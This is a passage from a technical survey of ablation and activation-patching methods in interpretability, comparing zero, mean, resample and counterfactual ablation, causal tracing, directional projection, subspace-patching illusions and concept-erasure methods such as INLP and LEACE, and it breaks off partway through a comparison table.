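The experimenter must also decide whether to average separately at each token position. Doing so preserves the differences between positions, but it can also preserve information from the tested prompt. If $n$ reference prompts reach a position and the tested prompt is among them, the mean still contains $1/n$ of the activation it replaces. At the last position of the longest IOI prompt, $n = 1$, so mean ablation would change nothing at the position where the model predicts the answer.

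Li and Janson pool the later positions to avoid this, while Li and Subramani average each position over all corrupted prompts long enough to reach it. Using corrupted prompts keeps the tested prompt out of the average, but a single long prompt can still dominate it. If the tested prompt's corrupted version is the only corrupted prompt that reaches a position, mean ablation becomes counterfactual ablation there.

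Averaging over token positions also causes problems if the first position is included. One of the massive entries in LLaMA2-13B averages about −1,278 at the first token. If a prompt has 20 tokens and the entry is close to zero at the other 19, the pooled mean is about −64, far from the entry's value at any position. Owen and colleagues avoided this by using one mean for first tokens and another for the rest.

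### What each method is good for

Zero ablation requires no reference set, so other researchers can repeat it without reconstructing one. It also directly measures how well the model would work if an engineer deleted the component to save computation, since a deleted component would not supply even its mean output unless the engineer added that back as a bias.

*Thinking Sparks!* makes a reasonable case for zero ablation on open-ended tasks. Mathematical problems vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that there is no obvious set of prompts to average over. In a pilot test on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the paper compared five "reasoning" heads with five heads from the base model. Mean ablation of either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper concludes that mean ablation fails to distinguish the two sets and uses zero instead. But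 the sets may simply have been about equally important, and a method isn't more accurate just because it finds a difference. The paper does limit its claim, taking a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely removed.

Mean ablation is better suited to controlled tasks such as IOI, where the prompts share a structure and the experimenter wants to know what the component contributes beyond that structure. It disturbs later layers less when the component's outputs form a single cluster. Zeroing can make a circuit look larger than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation. According to the paper, zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant later ones into unfamiliar states, so the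 circuit has to keep the irrelevant component.

In many experiments, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, the accuracy drops for circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with those under zero ablation, and their main conclusions held. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the two methods' effects correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Mean activations in these models are within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two methods insert almost the same value. In GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2, so agreement in newer models is little evidence that those results don't depend on the choice of method.

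## Does an activation taken from another input solve the problem?

Resample ablation inserts a value that the component produced on another input, while zero and mean ablation often insert one it never produced. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for this method in *Causal scrubbing*.

### The case for resampling

According to the Redwood team, researchers who ablate a component usually want to test the claim that "those activations aren't encoding any information that's relevant to this subtask", though later layers may still rely on the activations having their usual size and spread. If the claim were instead that nothing in the network uses the activations, the experimenter could replace them with enormous numbers, which would wreck almost any model. Resampling fits the weaker claim closely because it keeps the component's usual distribution of values and breaks only the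 link between the value and the current prompt.

The team has three objections to zero and mean ablation. First, both take the network out of distribution without a principled reason. Second, as an appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains, their effect on the measured score is unpredictable. Suppose a model that predicts numbers happens to give higher answers when some module is set to its mean, a value that never came up in training. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the model already guesses too high and harmful on data where it guesses too low, though the module may be irrelevant in both cases.

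The third objection is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. Suppose a model normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but has also learned during dropout training to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean is zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the fallback, so the score barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 an ordinary but wrong output, so the fallback never starts and the score drops.

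The first two objections are strong when a component is irrelevant. If later layers treat all of its real outputs alike, resampling doesn't change the model's output. For example, the unit in the previous section that is inactive at +1 and −1 but switches on at their mean would stay inactive. The third objection depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Resampling correctly shows that the model normally uses M2. But if the experimenter wants to know how much worse the model would do without M2, the small drop under zeroing is the better answer, because the larger drop under resampling comes from a false signal.

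The team also used resampling to test whole explanations of a model. A researcher states which activations matter for a behaviour and what each represents. The procedure swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap is harmless, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. In a two-layer model, the team tested an explanation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The swaps preserved 35% of the performance under a simple version of the explanation and 86% under a more detailed one.

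### A confident wrong answer

When a component carries relevant information, its replacement carries the same kind of information about a different prompt. In the idealised IOI model, suppose every reference prompt uses only John and Mary. Half of the draws happen to be right and leave the logit difference at about 3.56, and the other half reverse it. The average is 0, the same as under deletion, but on every run the model gives one name a much higher probability than the other. Counting only the two names, its average log loss is about 1.81, compared with 0.69 for even odds. The average logit difference alone therefore can't distinguish replacement from deletion.

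The percentages in *Causal scrubbing* include this effect in their baseline. A score of 100% means the loss equals the intact model's, and 0% means it equals the loss after randomly shuffling which output goes with which correct label. If the two-input classifier with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 always favours the correct label, its loss is 0.01 when intact and 2.31 after shuffling. A version that had lost all the information and gave even odds would have a loss of 0.69 and score 70%. The Redwood team chose this baseline because they want to explain why the model makes its particular guesses.

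In the linear case from the previous section, where the mean is the best constant, we can calculate the extra damage. Let $A'$ be an independent draw from the same distribution as $A$, with mean $\mu$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A' - A\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|A - \mu\|^2$$

because $A'$ and $A$ vary independently around the same mean. The squared error under resampling is therefore exactly twice the error under mean ablation. Both are total ablations, so half of the damage under resampling is spoofing.

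Real networks aren't linear, but Li and Janson found a difference in the same direction on IOI. Averaged over the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, the ablation loss gap was 0.0405 under mean ablation, 0.0559 under resampling and 0.0584 under zero ablation. Resampling did nearly as much damage as zeroing, perhaps partly because of how they aligned prompts of different lengths. When the other prompt was longer, they used only its first tokens, so at the position where the model has to predict a name, later layers could receive a head's output from the middle of another sentence.

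False signals can also cancel out and hide a component that matters. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always +1 or −1, and the explanation being tested is that this number doesn't matter, which is false. Resampling it changes +1 to −1 a quarter of the time, which reduces the error from 2 to 0, and −1 to +1 another quarter of the time, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score. The post recommends checking the loss on individual inputs. Comparing the altered output with the program's original output, as Li and Janson do with networks, would also reveal the problem, because the total changes by 2 on half of all runs.

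Resampling can supply an answer the model couldn't have found, if the choice of replacement depends on that answer. The Redwood team describes a model that is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model can't unscramble the number, so it guesses in easy rounds, declines in hard ones, and averages 0.25 points per round.

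Suppose an explanation falsely claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. The procedure may then replace a hard round with any input to which the explanation assigns the same answer. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the model happened to guess the right bit, so the model earns 10 points. The average over all rounds rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. Since the procedure used the correct answer to select the replacement, the replacement added information about that answer.

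### Is the mean only a cheap approximation?

In an online discussion of circuit tests, one researcher asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Another replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just overwrite activations, but that it biases the model toward one particular wrong output. The first researcher explained that they meant a more thorough kind of resampling, which tries many replacements and averages the results. On this view, mean ablation and a single random draw both approximate that average with less compute.

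If $f(x,y)$ is the result on prompt $x$ with replacement $y$, mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, while the thorough version computes $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)]$. The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $y$. Otherwise they can differ widely, as they do for the unit that switches on only at the mean.

The result also depends on what the experimenter averages. Averaging the loss over many draws only gives a more precise estimate of ordinary resample ablation, including its false signals. Averaging the output probabilities before computing the loss lets opposite wrong answers offset each other. In the two-input classifier, the averaged output is even odds, and its divergence from the intact output is 0.64 instead of 2.25, which is the value we would expect from deletion alone. But this method takes many runs per prompt, and the network doesn't make the averaged prediction in any of them. The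 replacement can also still conflict with other components during each run.

### When the replacements contradict one another

Testing a circuit means replacing many components' activations at once, and the experimenter has to decide whether to take the replacements from one prompt or several. Suppose two heads always write opposite values along some direction, one +1 and the other −1, so their sum is 0 on every prompt. If both replacements come from the same prompt, the sum stays 0. If they come from separate prompts, the sum is 2 or −2 half the time. Later layers never received such a sum in training, even though each head does produce its own value on real prompts.

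Separate draws can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose two heads add the same random error, +1 or −1, to the residual stream. The total is always 2 or −2, so its mean square is 4. With separate draws, the errors cancel half the time, and the mean square falls to 2. *Causal scrubbing* lists this among its limitations, because an explanation that ignores the correlation can receive too high a score.

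In their procedure, all the supposedly unimportant activations that feed one part of the explanation come from the same random input, and those that feed another part come from a different one. The team considered sampling every unimportant activation separately but gave two reasons against it in the appendix. First, researchers can divide the same network into parts in many equivalent ways, and each would lead to different sampling. Second, the team wanted each part's inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations found in training, but wasn't sure which correlations matter. This weakens the argument that a real activation is the principled choice, because the combination of activations has to be realistic too, and resampling doesn't determine which combinations are realistic enough.

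Taking every replacement from one prompt prevents conflicts among the replacements, but they can still conflict with the components that the experimenter did not replace. Using a single prompt also makes the false signal more consistent. If several heads mark the repeated name and all their replacements mark Mary, later layers receive an unambiguous signal for the wrong answer.

### Matching the prompts

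Counterfactual ablation reduces these conflicts, because a head that tracks only grammar or word position should produce about the same output on a prompt and its corrupted version. Li and Janson think this is the main reason the method is popular. In their IOI test, its average loss gap was 0.0296, about half that of resampling. But the replacement still depends on $x$, so some of this improvement may come from information that the ablation didn't remove.

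The choice of twin also determines what information the replacement passes to later layers. In the three-name IOI twin, neither John nor Mary is the answer, so the replacement shouldn't favour either of them. Similarly, for prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the model has to supply a later year, researchers change the first year to end in 01, which makes nearly every ending valid. By contrast, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in an IOI prompt with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. A head that marks the repeated name then marks Mary, although the original prompt repeats John. Even the three-name twin isn't entirely neutral, because the output of a head that detects repeated names would indicate that there are none.

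Matching also leaves in place whatever the two prompts share, which can hide components that are essential to the task. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, changing Angela Merkel to Joe Biden does not reveal components that represent only that the person is a political leader, or that the answer is a country.

The choice of the other input can change which circuit researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the subject in indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, they found at most one of the three main attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first mention and the indirect object instead, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

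Someone also has to construct pairs of prompts for each task, and the two prompts in a pair must usually match token by token. Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks, especially for more general behaviours. For example, if the behaviour is predicting the next word of ordinary prose, it isn't clear what a page of prose without the relevant information would look like.

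### Noise in place of a second prompt

Causal tracing, a 2022 method for finding where a language model stores facts, uses random noise instead of a second prompt. The experimenter first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The second run adds large random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Paris" much less likely. The third run keeps the noise but restores one component's saved activation. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that component presumably carries information needed to recall the fact.

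Adding too little noise leaves some information about the subject in the embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a slightly lower noise level than usual can let the model recover the right answer. A lot of noise makes the embeddings unlike those of any word, so every later layer receives an unfamiliar input.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely noticeable with replaced subjects. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

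Researchers had used that peak as evidence that MLP blocks in the early-middle layers recall facts. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak is an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens produced the more concentrated effect.

Their IOI experiments show some of what noise does inside the network. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name direct an average of 0.58 of their attention to it. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserves this pattern but swaps the two names. Adding noise to the second "John" instead makes the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

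Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This raised the score to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, on the scale where 0 is the corrupted score and 1 is the clean score. The score after noise was probably lower because the copying heads were still receiving corrupted signals from elsewhere.

Noise also made a head that detects repeated names appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for out-of-distribution effects tentative, but they recommend token replacement whenever suitable prompts exist.

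### Causal tracing with a constant

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a constant in place of noise. They replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a single trained vector, then restored the clean output of one or more layers. With $p$ for the probability of the correct answer in each kind of run, their measure of recovery is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\max(0,\ p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{restored}})}{\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{corrupted}}]}$$

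A value of 1 means that restoring the layers undoes all the damage. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The lower figure for the constant fits the expectation that noise leaves some information about the subject in place.

The two methods gave quite different results for the attention layers. The table shows recovery after restoring windows of five attention layers at the prompt's last token.

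| Attention windows | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest recovery in any window | 42.6% | 20.2% |
| Average for windows centred around layers 15 to 23 | 1.7% | 7.0% |

With the constant, the peak was in layers 30 to 34 and was about 25 times the average around layers 15 to 23, compared with only about three times with noise. Layers 30, 32 and 34 also each recovered more than 8% on their own with the constant. Causal tracing had relied on windows because the effects of single layers under noise were very small.

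The higher peak is partly a product of the method, because Li and Janson trained the constant to make restoration work as well as possible, although they measured the results on separate prompts. Training can't explain the lower recovery around layers 15 to 23, because it pushed toward higher recovery. Nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores these facts, so the sharper result isn't necessarily more accurate. Noise doesn't seem to err in a consistent direction. It produced a stronger peak than token replacement in the MLP blocks but a weaker one than the constant in the attention layers, so an experimenter can't correct for it by assuming that it always exaggerates peaks or always blurs them.

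## What happens when one direction is projected out?

The methods so far overwrite a component's entire output. But a component can carry several kinds of information at once, and a researcher may want to remove only one, such as the sentiment of a film review. Many attributes correspond roughly to a direction in activation space. For example, activations for positive reviews lie further along the sentiment direction than those for negative ones. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

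Let $h$ be the activation and $v$ a vector of length 1. The dot product $v \cdot h$ is the activation's coordinate along $v$, and directional ablation computes

$$h' = h - v\,(v \cdot h)$$

Projecting a unit direction $v$ out of an activation $h$ changes the coordinate along $v$ to $v \cdot h - (v \cdot v)(v \cdot h) = 0$ and leaves the coordinates at right angles to $v$ the same. Projection is therefore zero ablation of a single coordinate, and like zero ablation, it can add information instead of removing it.

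### Projecting to zero or to the mean

Suppose the coordinate averages 5 and varies by 1 either way. Projection sets it to 0 on every input. Even the inputs closest to zero move by 4, although no two inputs were more than 2 apart. The centred version subtracts only the deviation from the mean activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h - v\,\big(v \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

Plain projection sets the coordinate $v \cdot h$ to 0, while centred projection sets it to its mean, $v \cdot \mu = 5$, which moves no input by more than 1. Both remove the same information, so any difference in damage comes from the constant they put in its place. For instance, a later neuron that computes $\max(0,\ 3 - v \cdot h)$ outputs 0 in every normal run and after centred projection, but 3 after plain projection.

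Such large offsets occur in practice. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that activations after the last layer cluster far from the origin, so an uncentred projection can also change a model's answers to ordinary prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a projected vector may not land in a meaningful part of activation space, and that some models then produce nonsense.

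Centring doesn't always do less damage, though. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. One possible reason is that many units in these networks output exactly zero on many images, so later layers would receive zero more often than the mean.

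### A fair comparison with random directions

Researchers usually check a directional ablation by repeating it with random directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, using film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by less than 1%.

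In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average $1/d$ of an activation's squared length, so removing it usually changes the activation very little. A direction derived from real activations can capture much more, and removing it may do more harm simply because the edit is larger.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two Qwen2.5 models. They derived eight emotion directions, which together span seven dimensions, and projected out all seven without centring. They then had the models classify tweets as positive or negative.

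| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, emotion directions (points) | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Accuracy lost, seven random directions (points) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Squared length removed, emotion directions | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Squared length removed, seven random directions | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra accuracy lost at equal edit size (points) | 2.39 | 1.10 |

For the last row, Khan and colleagues removed only a fraction of the emotion coordinates, chosen for each tweet so that the edit was as large as the random one. Removing the emotion directions still did more harm than the random edit, but the gap was far smaller. On film reviews it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither significant after correction for multiple tests.

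The matched figures probably understate the effect of removing the emotion information completely. The squared size of the edit grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the random edits means removing only about 40% of each emotion coordinate in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The unmatched figures probably overstate the effect, because they include any harm from moving the coordinates to zero. Comparing a centred projection with random edits of the same size would better separate the effect of removing the information from that harm.

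Even a well-controlled result supports only a limited conclusion. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction for emotional valence from three language models and found that the models got worse at classifying sentiment, while removing a random direction had no such effect. The paper calls this causal evidence, as is customary, but adds that the experiment concerns a direction in the model's representation and doesn't test a circuit.

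### What centring leaves unsolved

Centring puts one coordinate at a normal value, but that value may not fit the other coordinates. Suppose the coordinate $x$ along $v$ varies between 4 and 6 as before, and another coordinate $y$ always equals $x - 5$. An input with $x = 6$ then has $y = 1$. Centred projection changes the pair from $(6, 1)$ to $(5, 1)$, although in normal runs $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 0$. A later layer can compute $|x - 5 - y|$ with two ordinary neurons. The result is 0 in every normal run but 1 after this projection. Plain projection is worse because it sets $x$ to 0, which makes the result 6.

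The information also survives, because $y$ still determines the original $x$. The only replacement for $x$ that fits $y$ is $5 + y$, which is the original value. When two coordinates are perfectly correlated, removing one of them therefore either changes nothing or creates a combination that never occurred in training. Weaker correlations make the conflict between the coordinates less severe. Some concept-erasure methods use labelled examples to find and remove the leftover information.

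### Swapping one coordinate between prompts

Subspace patching is the equivalent of resample ablation for a single direction. The experimenter takes the coordinate along $v$ from another prompt, whose activation is $h^*$, and keeps everything else:

$$h' = h + v\,(v \cdot h^* - v \cdot h)$$

Setting $h^* = 0$ gives plain projection, and setting $h^* = \mu$ gives the centred version. Researchers often swap the coordinate to locate an attribute. If the model then behaves as though the attribute had changed, they conclude that the direction represents it.

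Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this inference can fail in a network with three hidden neurons. The network takes in a number $x$, and its neurons hold

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x)$$

The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The second neuron is 0 on every input and the third equals $x$, so the network returns $x$. The first neuron also equals $x$ but is disconnected, meaning that no change to it can affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

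The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. If the input is 1 and we patch along $v$ from an input of 5, the activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, although the third neuron still holds 1. If we instead replace the full values of the first two neurons with those from the other input, the activation is $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

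In normal runs, the coordinates along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ are always equal, which keeps the second neuron at 0. The patch works by changing only one of them. This breaks the correlation and makes the second neuron active, with a value that depends on the first neuron's value.

Directional ablation has the same flaw. Projecting out $v$ turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is 0 for every $x$. If the inputs average 5, the centred version outputs 5 every time. In both cases the output no longer depends on the input, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network relies entirely on $v$. The third neuron still holds $x$, but the projection has moved a signal from the disconnected neuron into the dormant one, where it cancels the third neuron's contribution to the output. Zeroing the first two neurons would have had no effect on the output.

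### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The attribute was which of the two names comes first in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, where later heads use it to find the right name. The MLP block of layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

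They found each direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to train a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They trained one direction on the MLP's hidden neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between prompts with the two names in opposite orders and measured how far the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% means the two names' logits are equal on average, and a larger fall means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

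| What the patch replaces | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output on its own, was removed.

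In GPT-2 small, an MLP block computes 768 outputs from 3,072 hidden neurons, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from all later components, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads don't use it to decide where to attend.

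The table lists their two main tests for the illusion, which are patching the direction without its disconnected part and patching the whole component. They also compared how widely prompts spread along each part of the direction. In the MLP, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part did, as one would expect if the connected part were dormant. Finally, they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction is poor evidence about what the MLP has learned.

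They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two directions that both carry the name order and normally cancel out, so that patching one reveals a real signal. They consider this less likely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, whereas they argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a direction that gives a misleading result when patched. They recommend running methods like DAS on the residual stream and also checking a direction's role by other means.

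### The objection that nothing here is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a correct explanation. They apply it to the third neuron of the toy network, which carries the input to the output. The connected part of its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect, so the true direction would count as an illusion under this test.

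The 20% figure holds only if we don't rescale the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. But the mixed direction then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true direction keeps. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in the toy network, though not quite for the reason they give. GPT-2's MLP has hundreds of connected dimensions, so this problem doesn't directly apply there, and the result for the whole MLP doesn't depend on the test.

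They also argue that the GPT-2 evidence is weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can mislead, because a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. That warning is fair, but on IOI a 46.7% fall lowers the odds for the right name from roughly 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1, which is a real change even if the preferred name stays the same.

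Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, where patching a direction makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues raise a stronger objection here, that such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce.

The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 stores the name order. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended on 70% of prompts, while patching the MLP did so on 4%. The two groups disagree mainly about what to call an effect that appears only under intervention. Wu and colleagues regard it as a fact about the geometry of the network's representations, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. That view is reasonable for studying what the network could do,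 but it would still be wrong to credit the MLP direction when explaining how the network normally solves the task.

### Why a learned direction can outdo the whole activation

Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

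$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$. One direction's effect can therefore be larger than this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole change has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. If instead $w = (0, 1)$, the whole change has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion again, since the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

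With an angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

Training with an objective that rewards a larger effect will tend to produce such directions. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS directions at this last stage had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole activation's effect. When they trained from the same starting directions to match the whole activation's effect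 instead, the result was typically within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the cross-entropy objective.

The same thing happened in the middle of the network. In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge a film review and copied in activations from a review of the opposite sentiment. Copying the whole activation at the review's verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while copying only a DAS direction there produced 86%. When they held all later attention patterns fixed, the direction's effect also fell to 9%, so it had mostly worked by changing how strongly later heads attended to the verb.

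Their comparison also changes how to read some published scores. Tigges and colleagues reported that patching along a DAS sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b had 109.8% of the effect of changing the whole input. Patching the whole activation at the same place gives exactly 100%, so the extra 9.8 points aren't evidence of a better match to the model's own sentiment representation. The excess also may not be stable. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with the original code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%.

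One recommendation is to report the effect of copying the whole activation beside the effect of every learned direction. If copying the whole activation has no effect at some location, a learned direction's effect there isn't evidence that the network uses that direction. Researchers can also compute a direction as the difference between two classes' average activations, without training it to produce an effect. The effects of these directions mostly stayed close to the whole activation's effect, so they are less likely to mislead in this way.

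But the check only compares sizes, so it can't show that a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only swaps between prompts, so their figures don't measure how much directional ablation exaggerates. The formula applies to a small centred projection, with $\mu - h$ in place of $\Delta$. For a plain projection, $\Delta$ becomes $-h$, the full step to the origin. That change is often too large for the approximation to be reliable.

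## Do concept-erasure methods remove only the concept?

Concept-erasure methods use labelled examples to remove the information that projecting out a single direction can leave behind. A researcher collects activations, labels each with the concept's value, such as a word's part of speech, and edits the activations until no classifier of a chosen kind, usually linear, can predict the label. A linear classifier decides by comparing weighted sums of an activation's coordinates.

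Much work on concept erasure aims to keep attributes such as gender out of automated decisions. Interpretability researchers use the same methods to test whether a model relies on a concept. They erase the concept and measure how much worse the model performs. This test is valid only if the edit does nothing except remove the concept.

### How each method chooses what to remove

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

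1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project out every direction the classifier uses, so that its output no longer depends on the activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common label.

The repetition is necessary because many directions can each partly predict the label. Each round removes one direction when there are two labels, and up to 41 directions when there are 41 labels.

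*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) points out that removing the best predictor isn't always the most efficient way to make prediction impossible. Its method, R-LACE, is a game between a linear predictor that minimises its loss and a projection that removes $k$ dimensions to make that loss as large as possible. The game is hard to solve because the set of such projections isn't convex, so R-LACE searches the smallest convex set that contains them, alternating gradient steps between the predictor and the projection.

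For linear regression, the game has an exact solution. If the rows of $X$ are centred activations and $y$ holds the labels, the direction to remove is $X^\top y$, the covariance between activations and labels. INLP instead starts by removing the direction of the best regressor, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. These directions usually differ, so INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method, mean projection, which averages the activations in each class and projects out the difference between the two averages. Afterwards both classes have the same mean. On GloVe embeddings, which represent words as vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. The method's weakness is that a few outliers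 can pull a class mean away from most of its members.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for the smallest edit that makes the class means equal:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, which removes their correlations and gives every direction the same variance. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label, and $W^+$ reverses the whitening. LEACE therefore finds the part of the activation that covaries with the label and subtracts it.

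With two labels and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{w \cdot c}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}c$$

where $c$ is the difference between the class means. Mean projection removes the direction $c$, and INLP with a linear regressor starts by removing $w$. LEACE uses both, because it measures the label along $w$ and makes the correction along $c$.

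### The same four activations under each method

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two correlated features. The first, $x_1$, is independent of the label, and the second is the sum of $x_1$ and the label. The table extends their example to INLP.

| Activation | Label | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
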